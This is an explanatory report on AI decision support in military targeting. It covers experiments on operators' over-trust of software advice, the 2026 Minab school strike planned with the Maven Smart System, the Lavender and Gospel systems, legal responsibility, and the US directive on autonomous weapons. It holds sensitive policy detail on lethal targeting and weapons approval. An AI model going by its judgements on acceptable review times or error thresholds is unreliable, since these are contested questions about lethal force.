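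Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of rounds, about the same share as civilians. This probably overstates how much either group distrusted the software. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the cadet was already right and the software agreed, where keeping the answer doesn't show distrust.

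The comparison between cadets and civilians has other weaknesses. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians. They also scored 77 percent in practice, against 52 percent for the civilians. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from skill or effort, although the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

People can also die when operators trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

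In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian experiment that found a milder form of the same problem. They showed 81 officer cadets videos of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had correct or incorrect labels like those of recognition software, but neither kind made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In one set of videos, cadets were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Correct labels could have prevented some of those errors but had no detectable effect.

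Most evidence from more senior officers is about their attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They said they trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was more precise, and operated under some human control and international oversight. Their answers may not match how they would behave with a queue of targets to approve.

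The experiments differ too much to give a single rate of over-trust, but much of the variation probably depends on whether people could check the advice. Holbrook's participants could check it only against a fading memory, and those who were less confident deferred to it more often. The West Point cadets and the Australians could look at the aircraft or the stranger. An officer who sees only a name, a location and a score on a screen is more like Holbrook's participants, regardless of training.

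### Twenty seconds or five minutes

Checking also takes time. The most widely quoted review time comes from the war in Gaza, where the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected fighters. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton repeats reports that officers often approved its recommendations after only 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, consider early reports of approval within seconds probably incorrect. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE says Israeli procedures confine such systems to the early intelligence-gathering stage and require corroboration later. If so, a brief first review would matter less, provided the later check was thorough.

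An invented example shows how review time affects the number of errors caught. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. For each target, reading the software's summary takes 15 seconds, examining a recent image takes 45 seconds, checking a map of protected sites takes a minute, and asking a separate intelligence source takes three minutes. Across all 100 targets, the summaries reveal one error, the images two more, the map another two and the separate source another three.

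| Time per proposal | Checks that fit | Time for all 100 | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Summary | 33 minutes | 9 |
| 2 minutes | Summary, image, map | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5 |
| 5 minutes | All four | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 |

Most of the errors are not visible in the summary, so the reviewer with 20 seconds can miss them without being biased or careless. The unit would need nine reviewers to give each proposal five minutes and finish all 100 within an hour.

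A high volume of targets does not always force such quick reviews. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that produces 50 targets a day, while a human-led process might find 100 in a year. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift could spend more than nine minutes on each of the 50, so a 20-second review would reflect a decision about staffing or priorities. In DASH 2, by contrast, two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour for about 20 problems. A person reviewing one tool's options as they appeared would have about 0.6 seconds for each, so software would have to discard most of them before anyone looked.

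Slow approval has drawbacks too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, says planners told him that getting a target in Syria approved in 2015 could take over 45 days. The article describes software meant to shorten the process by combining several sources to find civilians in or near a proposed target. If it works, such software could make a short review more informative, but the reviewer would need to know how often it misses civilians.

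### Training, explanations and second checks

The West Point results suggest that military education can reduce over-trust, but they do not prove it or show which part of the education matters. A short introduction to AI could even increase over-trust. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, though this correlation does not establish that a course would have the same effect. Based on an experiment with pictures of real and artificial faces, Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by it. However, Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between participants' beliefs about AI and their errors.

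Warnings can also make people trust a tool too little. Dobos and colleagues told the Australian cadets that the labels might be wrong, and think this may have led some cadets to ignore the labels entirely. Practice with both good and bad advice is more promising, because it can teach people where a tool fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-trusting software when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Instructors could therefore plant errors in exercises, as long as they also counted how often trainees rejected good advice.

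Some experimental evidence supports telling people how far to trust a system. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The descriptions used in the experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right. In service, such a description helps only if it is accurate and reaches the operator. In 2003, the warnings from earlier tests had not reached the training courses for Patriot crews.

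A general label also does not show which of today's 100 proposals is doubtful. Detailed explanations might, but so far they have mainly made people more willing to accept recommendations. In the Israeli experiment, more information made participants as willing to act on software's intelligence as on a human officer's. That is an improvement only if they accept more good recommendations and fewer bad ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

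Deliberate delay seems to help little unless people use the time to gather evidence. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer before hearing the robot's and could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, yet they still gave way in most disagreements. The symbol was missing from that picture, so more time gave them no new evidence. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as allowing less time, so time pressure may not have been the cause.

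A second reviewer can supply the missing evidence by consulting a source that the software did not use. If each of two reviewers passed 8 percent of wrong proposals and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.6 percent would get past both. But if each also wrongly rejected 20 percent of sound proposals, again independently, the unit would lose 36 percent of them by requiring both to approve. Commanders under pressure to produce results may then be tempted to drop the second check.

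### Control before the attack

All these remedies improve how a person responds to a proposal already on the screen. Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that the more important choice often comes earlier, when software selects which options a commander sees. A commander can reject the one building the software highlights but cannot choose an alternative it filtered out. Kahn and colleagues note that their West Point experiment measured only what people did with bad advice, not whether they noticed something the software had failed to report.

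Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that a veto at the moment of attack comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They therefore want commanders to build their goals and limits into the software before it starts.

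Their model, adapted from signal processing, treats a system's behaviour, *A(f)*, as a mixture of components that change at different frequencies, *f*. The commander's intent and the rules of engagement change slowly, while responses to a moving target change fast. A weighting function, *W(f)*, strengthens or weakens each component, and the result, *S(f)*, is what the system does. In the simplest version, where the weights multiply the components, a weight of 1 would leave a response unchanged, 0.2 would cut it to a fifth, and 0 would remove it. A commander could keep full weight on staying inside an assigned area and reduce the weight on chasing targets that leave it.

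The model is still a proposal, with no trial results. It specifies how strongly a limit should act but not how to turn a legal judgement into a number. Article 36's objection to automating proportionality also applies here.

Simpler limits are easier to write and to check. A commander can restrict the area, the hours and the types of target, and can also cap the number of proposals so that reviewers have time to assess each one. If three reviewers each need five minutes per proposal, they can handle 36 an hour, and the software could be limited to that rate. Staff could also inspect a random sample of the options the software discarded, to see whether it was filtering out good ones.

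Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest legal limits. They worry that software can find lawful targets so quickly that armies will attack many they would previously have left alone. Under one proposal, a software-assisted strike would be presumed illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

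Limits set in advance work best for things that people can foresee. If a family enters a building an hour after the commander sets the rules, only a later check can catch that. Article 36's demand for human judgement in each attack therefore still matters, even when commanders have set good limits. Both kinds of control depend on the same information. A ban on attacks near hospitals does not protect a hospital that is missing from the map, and a reviewer with 20 seconds and the same map is unlikely to notice the omission.

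## Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. Some estimates reach 175, and there is no final count. The site had been a school for years, but the main US targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The officers who prepared the attack used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled decision-support system.

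The fullest account of the strike is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not published that inquiry, so most of what is known about the decisions is what those officials were willing to tell reporters.

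### From raw intelligence to a proposed strike

Project Maven began with software that tagged objects in imagery. The US company Palantir built the more capable Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion contract. Air Force Times reports that the system merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages, which are plans for attacking a set of targets. People review the proposals before anyone fires.

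Suppose a database lists a naval barracks, a satellite image shows a building at the same coordinates, and a radio signal comes from nearby. Maven can show all three on one map, so a planner doesn't have to search three systems, and it can suggest a cruise missile because the building does not move. But merging the data does not update the database entry. If the sailors left years ago and the signal comes from the base next door, the image and the signal will still seem to confirm that the building is a barracks.

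Language models were used in this work, but it is unclear how much. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Air Force Times says Claude is embedded in Maven. Neither report connects Claude to the strike on the school. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

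### A thousand targets in a day

US officials say that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure the pace of the decisions behind the strikes. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which summarises the Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days, when they previously had weeks or months for such work. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

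It is unclear how long anyone spent on each target. A single team working around the clock for four days would have had less than six minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while ten teams sharing the list would have had almost an hour. Software may have made that pace possible, but the officials blame the hurry on the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack.

A faster process also produces more mistakes if the records are no more accurate. If 99 percent of the entries are correct, a list of 100 targets will contain about one wrong location, and a list of 1,000 will contain about ten.

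### The record on the school

The evidence about the school's history is much stronger than the evidence about who knew of it.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A new wall separates the school from the naval base | Satellite images |
| 2017–2018 | Separate entrances, painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from above | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
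| February 2026 | Planners feed the site into Maven under its old classification, and it becomes a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school | Missile fragments, images and the reported internal finding. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility |

Planners could have identified the school from public sources. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026), who directs crisis advocacy at Human Rights Watch, cites a Reuters search that found years of online activity by the school. The school's website showed girls in uniform.

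The age of the planners' own images is less certain. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a June New York Times report that the planners used seven-year-old imagery, which did not show the school. That would date the imagery to 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already shows the pitch and the painted walls. The planners' image may have been less sharp or older than reported, or the people who looked at it may not have recognised a school.

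The analyst's note from 2019 shows that at least one person in US intelligence had seen the changes, but the note did not reach the database that planners used. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency was late in moving between two such databases, MIDB and MARS. Asked about this, the agency said only that its analysts work thoroughly.

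According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, UN investigators identified another possible error. They concluded that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials cited by Bloomberg describe a building that was on file as a military facility. The accounts could both be true if a report about the commander raised the priority of a building already on the target list.

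### Three dozen people and one assumption

Berliner Zeitung reports that about three dozen people were involved between the target's selection and the first launch, including intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers and the launch crew. Lawyers judged that the target was military, and specialists estimated the likely civilian harm. The commander made the required statements that the intelligence was sufficient and the precautions for civilians were adequate.

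In a statement that NDTV carried in June, the Pentagon said that "a human is always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. By that standard, the Minab strike was under human control.

The reviews failed because they shared a premise. A specialist who believes a building is a military facility will expect few civilians inside, so the estimate of civilian harm will be low and the attack will look proportionate. If each of 36 reviewers had an independent 10 percent chance of discovering the school, the chance that all would miss it would be about 2 percent. But if all 36 worked from the same database entry and none looked beyond it, having more reviewers would add no protection. The inquiry reportedly found that people all along the chain were very confident in the false classification.

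After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such harm. In Minab, they would have started by asking which civilians were in the area. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that their programme called for mapping civilians in real time before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The cuts left fewer than 20 staff on this work across the Pentagon and reduced the team at Central Command, which ran the attack on Iran, from ten people to one.

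No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attribute this to the cuts and to a decision to leave the group out of the planning. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. It is unknown whether one would have caught the mistake, though a map of local schools seems more likely to have shown the school than a file on naval bases.

### Accurate missiles, wrong building

The missiles apparently hit where planners had aimed them. The UN experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. Satellite images that Kumar describes show at least seven impacts in the compound, some in the middle of a building. One hit the roof of a medical clinic, which the law also protects.

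This is an excellent hit rate. But as in the supply-truck example, accurate guidance also made it less likely that a weapon aimed at the wrong target would miss harmlessly.

The same accuracy could have protected the children if the record had been correct. Just Security notes that the block also contained buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Being near a base does not make a school a military object, so precision is valuable in such places. Planners who knew about the school, and that Saturday is a school day in Iran, could have struck only the naval buildings at a time when no classes were under way.

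It is unclear whether anyone had a chance to call off part of the attack. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported air strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a teacher quoted by Common Dreams recalled two sounds at the same moment. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, the military might have been able to cancel the second missile, but only if someone had realised what the first had hit.

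### What AI contributed

The officials Bloomberg cites list over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. They say some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If so, those staff took the absence of an alert as evidence that the record was sound. This is a form of automation bias, but most experiments on deference test how people respond to bad advice rather than to the absence of a warning.

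Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This differs from Bloomberg's account, in which staff trusted software too much. Both accounts can be true only if the warnings came from a different program or reached different people. If CNN's sources are right, heeding the warnings might have saved the school.

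Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect something different from what the contract specifies. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. The change suggests that an automatic check was feasible, though it is not an admission of fault.

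In March, officials had told The New York Times that the strike was probably caused by ordinary human error rather than new technology. An earlier mistake that did not involve AI gives their explanation some support. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency, because their databases still listed the embassy at an old address.

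There is therefore no published evidence that AI created the false entry or chose the school by itself, and headlines about an "AI kill chain" overstate the evidence. AI may still have contributed. It made a very long list feasible in a very short time, and it may have led staff to think the data had already been checked. To find out, investigators would need Maven's logs, which could show what the system displayed about the site, whether it gave a warning, who, if anyone, dismissed it, and how long each reviewer looked. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* asks investigators to examine how the military may have used AI at each step and to publish the results.

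### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, Israel has used Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to recommend buildings to attack and Lavender to mark people as suspected fighters. Lavender infers its ratings from data such as a person's contacts and movements, so a rating may have been wrong from the start, unlike the Minab entry, which was correct until it went out of date.

Much of the public debate began with an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine and Local Call, which drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The report said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, with an error rate of about 10 percent. If both figures are right, it wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, both figures are among the disputed points, as is the time officers took to approve a target.

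The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact". Even a database can lead to a mistaken attack, since one wrong entry was enough to put the school in Minab on a target list. The risk depends on how much independent checking happens between the entry and the attack. The Cove points out that even if Israel's procedures were adequate, outsiders could not confirm this without documents.

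### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that AI weapons could leave nobody to blame. The paper concerns weapons that choose their own targets and learn from experience. Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose such a weapon kills surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and could not foresee everything it would learn. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict it. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that blaming any of them would be unfair, and that armies should not use such weapons.

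The usual reply is that the commander chose to use a weapon whose behaviour was hard to predict, and is responsible for taking that risk. This reply is strong when the commander knew how risky the weapon was, but weaker when the manufacturer or the commander's superiors gave false assurances. The state also remains responsible for what its forces do, whatever equipment they use.

People proposed, reviewed and approved the Minab strike, so it is not the kind of case Sparrow described, but responsibility is spread across many of them. An analyst saw the changes, but the officers who chose targets apparently did not see the analyst's note. Palantir considered the data the government's responsibility, while some government staff expected Palantir's software to catch bad data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is not met here, because nobody both understood what the system could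 do and accepted responsibility for the result.

The state's responsibility does not depend on finding such a person. Kumar writes that a government whose forces violate the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The US has usually made *ex gratia* payments instead, without admitting wrongdoing.

### Violation, war crime and command responsibility

The legal tests are harder to meet for individuals than for the state. US forces violated the laws of war if they did not do everything feasible to verify the target. This duty comes from Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. The US has not ratified the protocol, but Kumar explains that the duty binds it as customary law.

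The US military's legal manual offers a partial defence, since under its rules attackers are judged on the information available to them at the time and not every mistake is a breach. But information about the school had been available for almost a decade to anyone who looked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and more than 100 US-based experts in international law wrote in April that the strike probably broke the law.

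A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Inadequate precautions are not a war crime in themselves, but gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. A person is reckless if they know of a serious, unjustified risk and take it anyway. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Under US military law, "willfully" generally has a narrower meaning, that the person intended the act or its result.

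The UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the US was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission is not a court, and reasonable grounds are a much lower standard than the proof required in a criminal trial. The State Department rejected the findings.

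Some critics of the strike also doubt the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the war-crime analysis, although its author has no doubt that the US committed war crimes during the conflict. The legal scholar Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that indiscriminate attacks, such as the random shelling of a town, are typically not aimed at a specific military object, whereas the planners here aimed at one building, which they apparently believed was military.

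Another difficulty is that criminal recklessness has to exist in the mind of a particular person, so a prosecutor cannot combine the analyst's knowledge with the commander's decision to establish one person's guilt. CNN's report could matter most here, because an officer who saw a warning that the intelligence was old, understood it and approved the target anyway knew of the risk, while one who never saw the warning may only have been careless.

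Command responsibility, the doctrine under which superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, does not remove this difficulty. Its three main elements are that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a broader knowledge element, which covers military commanders who should have known. But the doctrine generally requires a crime by a subordinate, and there is none if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake. A commander who ordered the strike would be judged on their own knowledge and intent.

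The court would also need jurisdiction. Neither the US nor Iran has joined it, so either Iran would have to accept its authority over the attack, or the UN Security Council, where the US has a veto, would have to refer the case.

In US courts-martial, prosecutors charge offences under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which does not list specific war crimes. Charges such as murder or manslaughter are a poor fit for a targeting mistake. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests Article 92, which covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school.

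Past cases suggest that even this is unlikely. After US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war. It decided this was not a war crime because the attack on a protected site was unintentional, and it took minimal disciplinary action.

### Who could take the blame

If the military does punish someone, it may be a person who acted late in the process. The crew that launched the Tomahawks is the most visible but probably had the least chance to discover the school. A staff officer who clicked past a warning would be easier to blame, perhaps rightly, but may have had a deadline that left no time to check every old entry. After the Patriot losses in 2003, an Army board similarly recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the last order, although many of the causes were in training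 and design.

The people with more power to prevent the strike were further from it. They include those who left the analyst's note in an unconnected system, set the pace of the first day or cut the civilian-harm teams. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the cuts, and the inquiry began under his authority. Central Command appointed a general from outside its ranks to lead the inquiry, which gives it some independence from the officers who planned the attack but much less from Hegseth. Kumar argues that the inquiry should examine whether the cuts helped to cause the strike.

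A fair inquiry would therefore compare what each person knew with what they could change. An officer who ignored a clear warning should still be blamed despite the bad database. But punishing only that officer would make them a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the organisation's failures, and would leave the database, deadlines and staffing unchanged.

### Law, intent or disclosure

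Rules on verifying targets already existed and apply whether a strike is planned with Maven or on paper, so the law is not the main gap in this case. The US military code could address war crimes more directly, but the state's duty to make reparation does not depend on that. Lack of intent is a more serious obstacle because it may prevent a criminal conviction, especially under the US reading of "willfully". It would not prevent compensation for the families, discipline for neglect or a finding that the US broke the law.

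The largest gap is in disclosure. On 13 March, Hegseth promised to share the truth about the strike once the Pentagon had it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. By September, officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for several months. The US had not answered the UN mission's requests for information. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

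The Pentagon could withhold intelligence sources and still publish the age of the record, any warnings and the time each reviewer spent. Without these details, nobody outside the government can tell whether Maven displayed a warning, which bears on the part AI played, or whether an officer dismissed one, which bears on recklessness.

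## The US rule on human judgment and the dispute with Anthropic

After the Minab strike, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require this. The directive is an internal policy of the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

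The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles for AI and a flowchart for officials, but still did not forbid autonomous weapons. The policy sets conditions for developing and using them, and because it is not a law, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

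### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" on its own, even if a person supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. Most of the guided drones in Ukraine would therefore count as semi-autonomous.

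An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. One of the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen is therefore still semi-autonomous if the pilot designates one flight of four enemy jets and the software decides which to shoot first.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, so weapons such as the Hornet drone are hard to classify. It requires special approval for weapons that have both modes, but under its flowchart, a weapon can skip that step if officials intend to use it only in semi-autonomous mode.

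The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion appears to cover Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire at them. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) identifies a regulatory gap for AI that helps to develop targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close a similar gap by treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system.

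### Judgment without approval of each attack

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and no clause requires a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target, and leave the rest to the weapon. Article 36's version of meaningful human control would not allow this, because it requires human judgment in each attack.

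A flexible standard is useful because a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles can't study each one, while a strike on a building in a city may deserve hours of checking. But without a definition, it is hard to show that a given level of judgment was too low. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. DiNapoli is more favourable and argues that the department already applies meaningful human control in effect, though disjointedly, and should openly adopt it as its targeting standard.

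### One drone through the senior review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

There are four exemptions:

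- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against similar attacks on the same condition;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Suppose a company offers the US Army a small attack drone for destroying mobile rocket launchers. Whether the drone needs the senior review depends on how the Army plans to use it.

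| Use of the drone | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator marks one launcher on the video, and the drone steers itself in | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator sets an area of 20 by 20 kilometres and a two-hour limit, and the drone attacks any launcher of a named model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| The same, but a person watches the video and can abort | Autonomous, supervised | Yes, twice, because the drone is attacking and not defending |
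| The drone circles a US base and rams incoming drones while a person supervises | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| After approval for launchers, engineers retrain the drone to attack supply trucks too | Autonomous, modified | Yes, again, if the new targets fall outside the original approval |

For the second use, the three officials would check before development that the design keeps the drone within its area and two-hour limit, and makes it abort or ask for instructions if it cannot comply. They would also examine the plans for testing and the risk to objects that are not targets, such as civilian trucks that resemble launchers. Before fielding, they would want evidence that operators understand the drone, that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly, and that someone will monitor how it performs as conditions change. If they approve, an officer could launch the drone, and nobody would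 have to confirm the launcher it finds.

The fourth use shows the weakness of the exemptions, because a Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for the same exemption, even though Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense because crews have little time to respond to missiles, but that also makes misidentification more likely. An exempt weapon still has to go through testing and legal review, and commanders need the senior officials' approval to switch it to a non-exempt use, such as hunting launchers.

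In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. It is unclear how often officials have used the waiver or the review. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional report that no weapon was known to have gone through the review in the directive's first seven years. When a reporter asked again in 2023, the Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon.

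### Testing without a pass mark

The directive requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. Whenever the software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. For the launcher drone, this should mean trials with decoys, camouflage, jamming and civilian trucks, repeated after each retraining.

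The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

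Verifying a strict threshold would require many test encounters. Suppose the officials want 95 percent confidence that the drone attacks a civilian truck in fewer than one in 100 encounters. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance of *n* encounters without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at about 300 encounters. To verify a rate below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, or about 4,700 if the drone made one mistake.

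Few programmes could stage that many live trials, so testers would have to rely heavily on simulation, which the directive encourages for checking software changes. Simulated trucks help only if they look like real ones to the sensor. The figures also apply only to the conditions tested. Three thousand error-free encounters in a desert are little evidence of how the system would perform on a muddy road in spring, and a software update could invalidate all the figures.

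### The legal review of new weapons

Military lawyers must separately review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department plans to buy or modify, including those exempt from senior review. They ask whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. In practice, they check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For weapons that need senior approval, the lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

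Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires many other countries to review the legality of new weapons. The United States is not a party to that treaty and reviews weapons under its own policy.

A legal review covers the weapon and its intended use, not a particular attack. Lawyers could reasonably approve the launcher drone for use in a desert with no civilian traffic, but an officer who sent it over a busy town could still break the law. Machine learning makes the review harder. A rifle stays the same after it passes, but a software update may change which objects a drone recognises, so officials have to decide which updates count as modifications that need a new review.

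The department is also pressing for faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 gives lawyers 10 days to review such a weapon once they have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the 10-day limit applies "generally" and that the memo does not change the rules on when forces may use such weapons.

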